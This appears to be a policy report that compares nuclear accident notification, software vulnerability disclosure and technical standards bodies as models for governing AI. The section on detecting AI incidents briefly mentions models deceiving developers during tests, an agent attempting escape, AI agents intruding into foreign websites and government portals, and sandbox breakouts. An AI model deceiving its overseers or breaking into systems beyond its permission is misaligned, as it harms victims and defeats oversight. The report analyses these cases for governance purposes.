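The government must then notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith" of what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow up with the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and the likely course of events. It need only send what it knows at the time, so an unfinished investigation does not justify a delay. Each country must also name a contact point that is always available. The United States and China have not published this detail for their AI incident line.

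The duty has large gaps. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and a government can send the follow-up information in confidence. The country that had the accident also judges whether its effects abroad would be significant. The drafting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) shows that Italy's expert refused to accept this and argued that the duty to notify should remain until it became clear that an accident would not affect other countries. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed to require notice whenever a release led a government to take emergency measures to protect its own population. That would have been a better trigger, because an evacuation is much easier to verify than an official's forecast. At Chernobyl it would have required a warning no later than Monday's Politburo meeting.

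The Soviet delegate, Boris Shcherbina, told the September conference that his government had been slow because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross the border. This may be true of the first day, since Ryzhkov told the Politburo that the reports on Saturday had been fairly calm. The explanation is harder to believe for Monday, when the leaders knew about the cloud over Vilnius.

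A dispute over nuclear weapons nearly prevented an agreement. Until the day before the experts finished, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any explicit or implicit mention of weapons. He cited national security and argued that weapons accidents were not a large enough hazard to include. Under the compromise, Article 3, countries "may notify" others of accidents outside the main definition. The five nuclear-weapon states then promised to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, and China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) confirmed this in writing two months later. The exemption for weapons does not extend to military reactors, because the convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located".

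The rivals could agree partly because an accident warning reveals little about how a reactor works, and partly because both wanted to keep building reactors. Italy's expert said his government would have difficulty developing nuclear power without public support, and other delegations in Vienna said the agreements would help restore public confidence.

### What governments and operators added

The convention is meant for emergencies and does not spread the lessons of smaller failures. Governments and electricity companies share those lessons through other arrangements, one of which is older than the convention.

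| Arrangement | What participants share | Who receives it | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Facts about an accident that may harm another country | Affected countries and the IAEA | Binding, without penalties |
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), 1990 | A severity rating from 0 to 7 | The public | Voluntary |
| International Reporting System for Operating Experience, early 1980s | Analyses of events at power plants and their lessons | Participating countries, with restricted access | Voluntary |
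| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), 1989 | Peer reviews and reports of events | The reviewed operator; members share wider lessons | Condition of membership |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996 | National reports on laws, regulators and plants | Other parties; many governments also publish them | Binding, without penalties |

INES gives the public a common measure of an accident's severity, but not its cause. Each step up the scale represents an event roughly ten times as serious. Governments rate their own accidents, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, and a month later raised it to 7, the same level as Chernobyl.

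Engineers learn more from the reporting system that the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. National coordinators submit analyses of what failed and why, even for events that hurt nobody. Access is restricted, which makes it easier for countries to describe a weakness frankly.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) belongs to the companies that run nuclear plants. They founded it in Moscow in 1989, before the Cold War ended. WANO sends teams of engineers from other operators to look for weaknesses in a plant. Their report is confidential, so the plant's managers can speak openly to people who run similar reactors. But a neighbouring government has no right to see the report and cannot check whether the plant has corrected the problems.

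Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report about every three years on their civil nuclear power plants. Other parties send written questions and discuss the answers at a closed meeting, but no international inspector can order a plant to shut down.

### Why regulation stayed national

After Chernobyl, Blix said that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards. The 1994 *Convention on Nuclear Safety* instead commits its parties to general principles, and they reaffirm in its preamble that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over an installation. Governments license the plants, often own them, and must find replacement electricity if one closes. A strict common standard could have forced countries with old Soviet designs to close reactors they depended on, while a lenient one would not have helped countries with stricter rules.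 Engineers could still learn from each other's accidents without agreeing on a common standard.

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require designers of new plants to prevent releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The same objective would apply to improvements at existing plants. The parties could not agree on the amendment at a conference in Vienna in February 2015, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different obligations, but the cost of upgrading old reactors probably mattered as well.

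The parties settled for the non-binding Vienna Declaration, which has a similar objective for new plants but includes only "reasonably practicable" improvements for old ones. The attempt to harmonise rules therefore failed, but governments kept exchanging national reports and agreed to cover the declaration's aims in them.

### Two Russian cases

In late September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that forms in reactor fuel. The IAEA asked European monitoring networks for measurements, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. The agency also asked 43 member states in the region about a possible source, and none reported an event that could explain the readings.

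Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) traced the 2017 ruthenium cloud in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, using about 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of ground deposits. They ruled out a crashed satellite and a source in Romania. The data pointed to a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent fuel, possibly Russia's Mayak complex. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* explains that Romanian stations were especially useful because they took readings several times a day, while most European sites took them weekly. Four places within 20 km of Mayak also had high concentrations in the last week of September.

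A second study, *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020), examined stable ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna. The isotope mixture matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor and did not match fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from that type of reactor.

Russian authorities have repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved. According to a rebuttal quoted in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, the plant's automated systems would have recorded a release of that size, and an international inquiry found the accident scenario inconsistent with the facts. A Russian nuclear safety institute set up that inquiry. The measurements are much stronger evidence than the denials, although they cannot show what went wrong inside the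 plant.

Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention. Air concentrations elsewhere in Europe were far too low to endanger health, so Russian officials could argue that the release was not significant for another country's safety. Italy's expert had objected to this loophole in 1986.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The defence ministry first described an accident with a liquid-fuel rocket engine and said radiation was normal, although the nearby city of Severodvinsk had reported a brief rise. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that its staff had been working on a nuclear power source. Russia's weather service later named the short-lived isotopes it had found, and many foreign experts took them as a sign of a reactor. An American diplomat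 said in October that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered missile.

Stations built to detect nuclear tests picked up the explosion's seismic and sound waves, so foreigners could confirm when and where it happened. But several radiation stations in the Russian part of the same network stopped sending data within days. No country is known to have received dangerous fallout, and neither the convention nor the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary promises clearly required a warning.

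Independent detection could thus show that an accident had happened, roughly where, and, with enough material, what kind of fuel was involved, but not what had caused it. After Chernobyl, other countries learned much about the cause from Soviet experts at an IAEA review meeting in August 1986.

### Can foreign governments detect an AI incident?

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends drawing on the IAEA's work for ideas about credible compliance in AI. The analogy is weak in one important respect, because most AI incidents leave nothing for foreign instruments to detect. Notification after Chernobyl was credible largely because other countries had instruments that could detect an accident a government had not reported. Sweden, for example, had been able to confront Moscow with a radioactive filter. If a model deceives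 its developer during a test, or an agent tries to escape and fails, the evidence stays on the company's computers, and a foreign government would not know to ask about it.

The best reply is that agents that break into foreign systems leave evidence with their victims. Outside researchers were able to use such evidence to document what OpenAI's agents did on DseWiki, the German website. Foreign governments also need to hear about these intrusions more than about other incidents, because their own systems are at risk.

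But victims first have to notice the incident. At Forsmark, a radiation alarm sounded when people walked through a gate, whereas Services Australia learned of the agent in its Medicare portal only from OpenAI.

An AI incident is also harder to trace to its source than a nuclear accident. The isotopes in a radioactive cloud and the wind that carried it are hard to disguise, but an AI agent can work through a rented server in a third country. The agents on DseWiki identified themselves, but investigators cannot count on others to do so. Even a victim with good logs can see only what the agent did, not which safeguards its developer had removed.

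Governments could narrow this gap by using monitoring set up for other purposes. Sweden already had air filters because of weapons tests, and cybersecurity agencies already watch networks for criminals and spies. These agencies could pool records of suspicious activity by AI agents, much as 176 stations in 29 countries contributed readings that helped trace the ruthenium, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

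Monitoring would not reveal near misses inside an AI laboratory. Nuclear operators share theirs through confidential reports and peer reviews. They have good reason to do so, because an accident at one plant damages public support for all of them, and operators in different countries rarely compete for the same customers. AI developers may also be harmed by one another's accidents, but they compete directly almost everywhere. Some already hesitate to let independent evaluators publish freely, and they would probably be more reluctant to accept reviews by a rival's engineers.

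## National rules on reporting software flaws

Other countries can detect a radioactive cloud with their own instruments, but the person who finds a software flaw may be the only one who knows about it. Finders still regularly report flaws to companies abroad. In September 2021, China began requiring software companies to report flaws to the government within two days and limited whom finders may tell outside the country. Researchers used the finders' names that software makers often publish to look for a decline in Chinese reports. Chinese reports to Microsoft fell steeply, but the decline began more than a year before the rule took effect, and an American trade restriction explains it better.

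### From private report to public number

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the public hears about it after the maker has had time to write a repair, or patch. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Google, which allows other makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The delay matters because anyone who learns of a flaw before the patch can use it to break in.

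The flaw then usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which most of the world shares. With this number, a hospital in Kenya and a security company in Japan can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. By 2023, nearly 300 organisations, from device manufacturers to security firms, could issue these numbers, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue with money from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Reporting to the catalogue is voluntary.

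Chinese researchers are among those who find the most software flaws. About a quarter of the Microsoft entries that Scott and colleagues examined credited an organisation in China.

### China's two-day rule

The 2021 regulation applies to "network product providers", a term that covers makers of hardware and software. A provider that learns of a flaw in its product has two days to send the industry ministry the product's name and version, the technical details and the likely harm. The ministry passes the report to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. People who find a flaw may not publish it before the maker has a fix, unless they go through the ministries. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, describes the two-day duty as current law.

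Article 9 forbids people from sharing information about undisclosed flaws with overseas organisations or individuals "other than network product providers". A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Windows may therefore tell Microsoft, but not a foreign security company or government agency that could protect users while Microsoft works on the patch. The regulation does not mention AI models. If it covers them, a Chinese researcher who got past an American model's safeguards could tell the developer but not AISI.

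The exception still lets information about a flaw reach those who can patch it, but that information may then return to China. Cary and Del Rosso interpret the two-day reporting duty as applying to any company that does business in China, and they found a few foreign firms that report flaws in their own products to the ministry's database for industrial equipment. Scott and colleagues find it unclear how far the rule applies to multinationals, and suspect that the vagueness is deliberate.

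### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Log4j is a free program that records what other software does, and developers have built it into thousands of products. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a victim's computer. On 9 December Chen warned them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, and Apache released a patch the next day. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an American government inquiry.

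The Chinese government told the board that Alibaba had informed the industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache. Someone else had already told the ministry on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The company said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and promised to improve its compliance.

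It is unclear which rule Alibaba broke. South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* points out that the regulation requires companies to report flaws in their own software but only "encourages" them to report flaws in other people's. The duty might still have applied if Alibaba's own products contained Log4j. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on its partnership contract. The ministry did not answer the American board's question about a sanction.

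By all accounts, the ministry punished Alibaba for telling it late, not for telling Apache. The regulation requires companies to notify the maker of a faulty component immediately. But a Chinese engineer could still conclude that it is safer to tell the ministry first, or to tell nobody abroad, and the board worried about this kind of "chilling effect".

### Did Chinese reports to foreign makers fall?

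Scott and colleagues collected security notices from Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat. The number of entries ranged from 335 for F5 to 14,740 for Apple. They assigned each credited organisation to a country and counted the credits each month. They looked for changes at three dates: July 2020, when the reporting duty first appeared in a draft; July 2021, when the government published the regulation; and September 2021, when it took effect.

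Apple and VMware showed no significant change at any of them. F5 credited no Chinese organisations. At Red Hat, Chinese credits had dropped in April 2017, too early for the rule to be the cause, and their share began to recover in August 2020.

At Microsoft, Chinese credits fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed at about that level. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, the team fitted a statistical model to the earlier months, using reports from other countries as a guide to overall activity. The model predicted about 27 Chinese credits a month. The actual average of about 11 was 61% lower, with a 95% interval from 37% to 86%. A model like this can show that something changed in July 2020 but not what, and the team had only one predictor, while the modeling software's developers recommend at least five.

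Most of the drop came from Qihoo 360, a Chinese security firm that accounted for 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies. Scott and colleagues also considered whether Qihoo had lost interest because Microsoft cut some of its rewards, but other companies kept reporting the kind of flaw Qihoo had specialised in.

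Two smaller Chinese firms more than doubled their reports after July 2020, which is evidence against a general fear of the coming rule. Tencent's credits fell from 190 to 11, but the decline began some months later, so Qihoo's listing does not explain everything.

Some of Qihoo's findings may have reached Microsoft without appearing under its name. For about five months, the number of reports credited to individuals, to organisations of unknown nationality or to nobody rose by a similar amount. Scott and colleagues suspect that Microsoft was working through a backlog of Qihoo's reports without naming the source. Total reports to Microsoft then declined, which suggests that users were eventually worse off.

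This evidence cannot rule out an effect from the regulation. The data end in 2022, less than a year after the regulation took effect, and flaws can take months to become public. Chinese credits at Microsoft had also fallen so low by September 2021 that a further decline would have been hard to detect.

A second Atlantic Council study, by Cary and Del Rosso, has more striking numbers, but they measure something different. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, and only ten in 2022. One possible reason is that the database now waits for a patch before it publishes a flaw. Cary and Del Rosso also infer that the ministry is probably not telling the makers about these flaws, because if it were, the makers would have issued patches and the entries would have appeared. That is plausible, but a Chinese database cannot show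 what researchers report directly to makers abroad.

The study's only direct evidence on that point comes from one unnamed foreign company. The company reported its own flaws to the ministry, received no reports about its products in return, and saw a significant decrease in reports from China. Its experience could have many causes, including those that Scott and colleagues found at Microsoft.

An earlier Chinese measure had a much clearer effect. In 2017 the police ministry stopped researchers from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, where Chinese teams had dominated and demonstrated flaws that were later repaired. The firm Beijing Chaitin said it would give priority to a database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Officials can easily enforce a travel ban, whereas the 2021 regulation lets researchers email the software's maker.

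### The catalogue that nearly stopped

A government that pays for a service other countries depend on can also interrupt sharing by letting the funding lapse, without restricting anyone. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE catalogue would expire on the 16th. The website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new entries, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025). MITRE expected this to harm national databases, security tools and the response to attacks.

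The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA extended the $57.8 million contract for 11 months at the last minute. If the contract had lapsed, people who found flaws could still have emailed the software's makers. But without new CVE numbers, defenders in different countries would soon have struggled to match one another's warnings.

Funding for the CVE catalogue now looks safer. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, which appears to have become a protected item in CISA's budget. However, the catalogue's own board cannot see the terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported in June that a planned amendment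 to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law. That would make another lapse less likely, but it would also tie the catalogue more closely to one government. The CVE Foundation, a non-profit that launched on the day the contract expired, was meant to make the programme more independent.

By late 2026 the more pressing problem was the volume of new entries. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that the catalogue had gained more than 67,000 entries by 18 September, partly because AI models such as Mythos now find flaws so quickly. CISA published a plan that month to improve the quality of entries. In November, O'Flaherty's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reported that critics still regard the programme as a single point of failure.

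### Parallel databases and a 24-hour duty

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a vulnerability database in May 2025. An EU directive had called for it in 2022, before the funding scare, although the timing made it look like a response. The database gives flaws European numbers and lists the CVE numbers beside them. This duplication does little harm as long as the two stay linked, and Europe could record new flaws there if American funding fails. But the database takes much of its content from CVE, so it would be a weaker substitute than its size suggests.

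China's industry ministry has gone further towards a separate system. Its database has its own numbering scheme, and Cary and Del Rosso found that only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number could use it, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. Foreign defenders can look up a flaw by its CVE number in the European database but have no access to the Chinese one.

The EU has also introduced a reporting duty that is faster than China's but much narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national emergency team and to ENISA. The team normally passes them to its counterparts in other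 member states, though it can delay this for security reasons. The Act does not forbid people who find flaws from telling others abroad about them.

A company that sells its products worldwide may have to report the same flaw to both EU and Chinese authorities before it has a patch. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* warns that multinationals will struggle to meet China's two-day deadline while complying with American export controls on cybersecurity technology. They risk criminal prosecution in the United States if they break the export rules, and fines in China if they report late.

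### Should the government hear first?

A government that hears of a flaw early can protect hospitals and power companies before attackers learn of it. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* argues that critics have largely overlooked this defensive purpose. Cary and Del Rosso, who are among the critics, concede that if Chinese security firms can read all the ministry's reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists, whereas American firms often have to wait for a CVE number or an attack on a customer. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the Chinese firms have this access.

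China's CNCERT/CC shares reports of software flaws with partners that include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a contractor for the Chinese military. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was delaying the publication of severe flaws so that its hackers could use them. Cary told The World (2024) that an American equivalent would be a law requiring companies to report flaws to CISA, with the CIA and the National Security Agency as partners in the database.

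Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using previously unknown flaws more often, and called the regulation a likely cause. Microsoft had less than a year of data. In the Log4j case, the American board examined classified intelligence and found no sign that Chinese or other state hackers had used the flaw before it became public.

American agencies also review the serious flaws they discover and keep some for their own hacking, and Britain, Canada and Australia have published parts of similar procedures. These procedures mainly cover flaws that the agencies find themselves, while the Chinese regulation also gives the government information about flaws that companies find. This early notice helps defenders only a little. Makers took nine days on average to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019, according to figures from the security company Mandiant that Cary and Del Rosso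 cite. A ministry can do little to protect private networks in that time, but an intelligence service can use the flaw if even one of its targets is still unpatched.

The EU's reporting duty is easier to defend because it covers flaws that attackers already know about, so an agency that misused a report would add less to the danger. But a collection of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for foreign spies, whoever holds it.

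Foreigners cannot check how a government uses its early knowledge of software flaws. This would also be true if the White House got its reported request to test new AI models before AISI does, since American agencies could use the flaws a model finds to break into foreign networks. China's regulation at least lets whoever finds a flaw tell the company that can fix it. In both cases, foreign defenders have to wait, although they may be running the same software.

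## International standards bodies and the tests that audits rely on

AI auditors have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue, which gives a software flaw a single number so that defenders in different countries can discuss it. Governments have not agreed how to measure whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, so an auditor's certificate from one country is hard to compare with one from another. International standards bodies exist to settle such questions, and their engineers kept working together through the Cold War, but as of early December 2026 none appears to have published a standard test for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

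### One model, two certificates

Suppose two countries refuse to certify any model that completes a simulated network attack in at least half of its tests. In the first country, the agent gets one attempt per test. In the second it gets ten, and the testers count a success if any attempt works. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did in the British and American test, would score 10% in the first country. If the attempts are independent, its expected score in the second is

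1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The first country would certify the model and the second would reject it, even though the pass mark and the model's ability are the same in both.

A technical standard can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools and the scoring rule.

### From telegrams to screw threads

In the early 1850s, clerks at some European borders had to write out telegrams and hand them to the neighbouring country's operators. Twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union, now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in Paris in 1865. They adopted Morse code and common rules on charges. Connecting their networks was less risky for governments because each state kept the right to stop private telegrams that seemed dangerous to it, and to suspend its service altogether.

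Engineers founded the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in London in 1906. Its members were national committees, and one of its first tasks was to standardise the ratings of electrical machines. A motor's rating states how much power it can deliver without overheating. That figure depends on how long testers run the motor and how hot they let it get, so buyers could not compare the ratings of German and American motors until engineers agreed on the test.

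A separate federation, the ISA, began work on standards for mechanical parts and other non-electrical goods in 1926. It was strongest in continental Europe, and British and American engineers, who measured in inches, took little part. The Second World War cut its members off from one another, and they suspended it in 1942. The Allies set up their own standards committee in 1944. Delegates from 25 countries met in London in October 1946 and replaced both bodies with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which started work in February 1947.

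Much of the ISA's technical work stayed in use after the ISA ended. ISO's first publication, in 1951, set 20°C as the standard temperature for measuring industrial parts, a figure the ISA had agreed before the war. West Germany joined ISO that year, and Japan joined in 1952.

### Standards across the Iron Curtain

The Soviet Union helped found ISO and stayed in it throughout the Cold War. A Soviet official was its president from 1962 to 1964, including during the Cuban missile crisis. JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, in their history *Engineering Rules* (2019), attribute much of this durability to the engineers on its committees, who typically regarded standard-setting as a public service. They tried to balance the interests of makers and users, and they looked for consensus on voluntary standards.

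The subject matter probably helped as well, because neither superpower gave away much by agreeing on the shape of a screw thread. Colour television was harder because national industries had competing systems to sell. France and the Soviet Union backed SECAM, while West Germany promoted PAL. Meetings under the ITU in 1965 and 1966 failed to choose between them, and Europe ended up with both. Broadcasters could still exchange programmes by converting the signal, so the failure cost money but did not isolate either side. Scores from different AI tests are harder to convert into one another.

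### Who gains from a standard

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli are more sceptical of engineers' neutrality in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They argue that a common standard benefits nearly everyone, but the costs of switching fall on companies whose products do not already comply, so companies fight to have their own designs adopted. They say European companies tend to do better at this in ISO and the IEC than American ones, because Europe's centralised national standards bodies can inform companies early and present one position. The American system consists of many competing organisations, and American companies often learn of a proposal too late to change it.

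The same could happen with a test for AI agents. A developer whose own safety team already uses the chosen method would save money and could train its models with the test in mind. A government might also favour a method that makes its companies' models look safe.

### What trade law requires

Standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, gives them some legal weight. A government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety. In 2002 WTO judges enforced this duty against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species even though an international food standard allowed Peru to use it, with a qualifier, for another.

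The agreement also counts national security as a legitimate aim, so a government can try to justify a different rule on that ground. Article 10.8 lets members withhold any information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. So the agreement can push two countries towards the same AI test without giving either a right to see the other's results. It also covers only goods, so an AI system built into a car would fall under it, but a model that customers use over the internet would more likely count as a service.

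China came close to testing the security argument in 2003, when it announced that wireless network equipment sold there would have to use a Chinese encryption standard called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to use it. China suspended the plan in 2004 after American protests and proposed WAPI to ISO and the IEC, whose members rejected it in 2006 in favour of a rival design that most of the world already used. Chinese representatives accused the rival design's American backers of unfair tactics, but China stayed in both organisations.

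### A certificate for the company

ISO and the IEC set up SC 42, a joint committee on AI, in 2017. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. SC 42's best-known publication is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard from December 2023. To be certified, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

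The standard does not require the outside auditor to test a model, and it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A foreign regulator could infer from it that the company had a process for managing risk, but not how often one of its agents would break out of a sandbox.

SC 42 is also writing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. The overview, published in November 2025, adapts general software-testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (SGS, 2026) describes a planned part on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Singapore proposed another part, on systems that generate text from prompts. Its agencies said standard methods would make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026).

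In April 2026, more than 35 national bodies, including the American and Chinese ones, sent experts to Singapore to discuss the proposal. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that ISO standards usually need several years of review and balloting. In mid-2026, ISO still listed Singapore's part as a newly registered project.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act relies on standards more than most laws do. A company that follows a harmonised European standard gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must show that it broke the law. The European Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because its aims and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act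 requires.

The Commission moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered. The experts also argued about working methods and who could take part.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let overdue drafts skip the final vote if national members had supported them at the earlier consultation stage. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the wider plan to speed up the work, which included a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus.

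The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). By then legislators had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

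All ten areas concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and law enforcement. A frontier developer that refused to sign the Code of Practice would therefore have no harmonised standard to follow instead.

### American and Chinese programmes

In the United States, NIST writes voluntary guidance that often influences international work. It published a draft on automated benchmark tests in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concedes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In August it published a second draft, on evaluating AI systems across many uses, which it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

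China has a larger programme. An industry ministry official said in August that the country had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to UDN's *產業升級 陸成功研製200項AI關鍵標準*. Seven national standards issued in June cover how AI agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. etnet reports that the market regulator intends to make the rules on identity codes mandatory eventually. These codes might help investigators trace an agent that broke into a foreign system, if its developer had registered it and foreign authorities could look it up.

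People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of the 78 standards China leads cover basic subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular industries. The total exaggerates China's influence on safety, since many of the 49 concern matters like smart cities and manufacturing. ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data-quality standard whose drafting China led, is a stronger example of that influence. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) reports a Chinese standards official's claim that EU bodies use it as a reference when assessing compliance. If so, European regulators are relying on Chinese-led technical work while their governments compete with China over the technology.

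### Does any standard test for dangerous capabilities?

No published standard from these bodies appears to do so. The closest document is an American draft on "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then comparing their performance on a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft on 24 November, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The network of safety institutes left this subject out of its own guidance in July.

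| Document | Status in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | How a company manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 42119, red teaming and generative AI parts | In development | Attacking systems to find faults; assessing the quality and safety of text generators |
| EN 18286 | Published in July | Quality management for high-risk systems |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft in January | How to run and report automated benchmarks |
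| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft in November | How to measure uplift |
| Chinese standards for connecting agents | Published in June | Agents' identity, communication and use of tools |

Britain's institute is at an earlier stage. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) proposes working with companies to develop practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". It does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

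Tshilidzi Marwala, in UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, argues that countries should recognise one another's certificates when an AI system meets strong safety standards from an inclusive body such as ISO. For frontier models, those certificates would currently rest mostly on management procedures. Drug regulators also rely on inspections of procedures, but they require tests of the drug as well.

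Anyone can buy an ISO standard, so test questions published in one would be available to weapon-makers and to developers who might train their models on them. A standard could instead describe the procedure and leave the questions to trusted testers. But if American and Chinese testers each wrote their own secret questions, the two tests might differ in difficulty. To compare results, the testers would have to share some questions or run both sets on the same model. Either would require cooperation between governments, which a public standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

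### Are the committees neutral ground?

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which some participants said standards encourage consolidation, because people settle on one text instead of writing dozens. One argued that standards are strong because they are not political instruments. Others complained that small organisations struggle to take part in ISO's work, and that the EU's standards could become a global benchmark through a process outsiders can hardly influence.

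Governments regard the standards committees as a place to compete. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page on the American institute under its latest name, lists "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the institute's tasks. Chinese officials describe their country's progress as a move from taking part to leading.

Rivalry has also disrupted technical discussion. After the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether their engineers could discuss technology in standards committees where Huawei was present. Some held back, while Huawei continued to participate. American officials realised that the restriction was weakening American influence, so the department changed its rules in June 2020 to let Americans share certain technology with Huawei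 for standards work, and in 2022 it widened the exemption to other listed companies.

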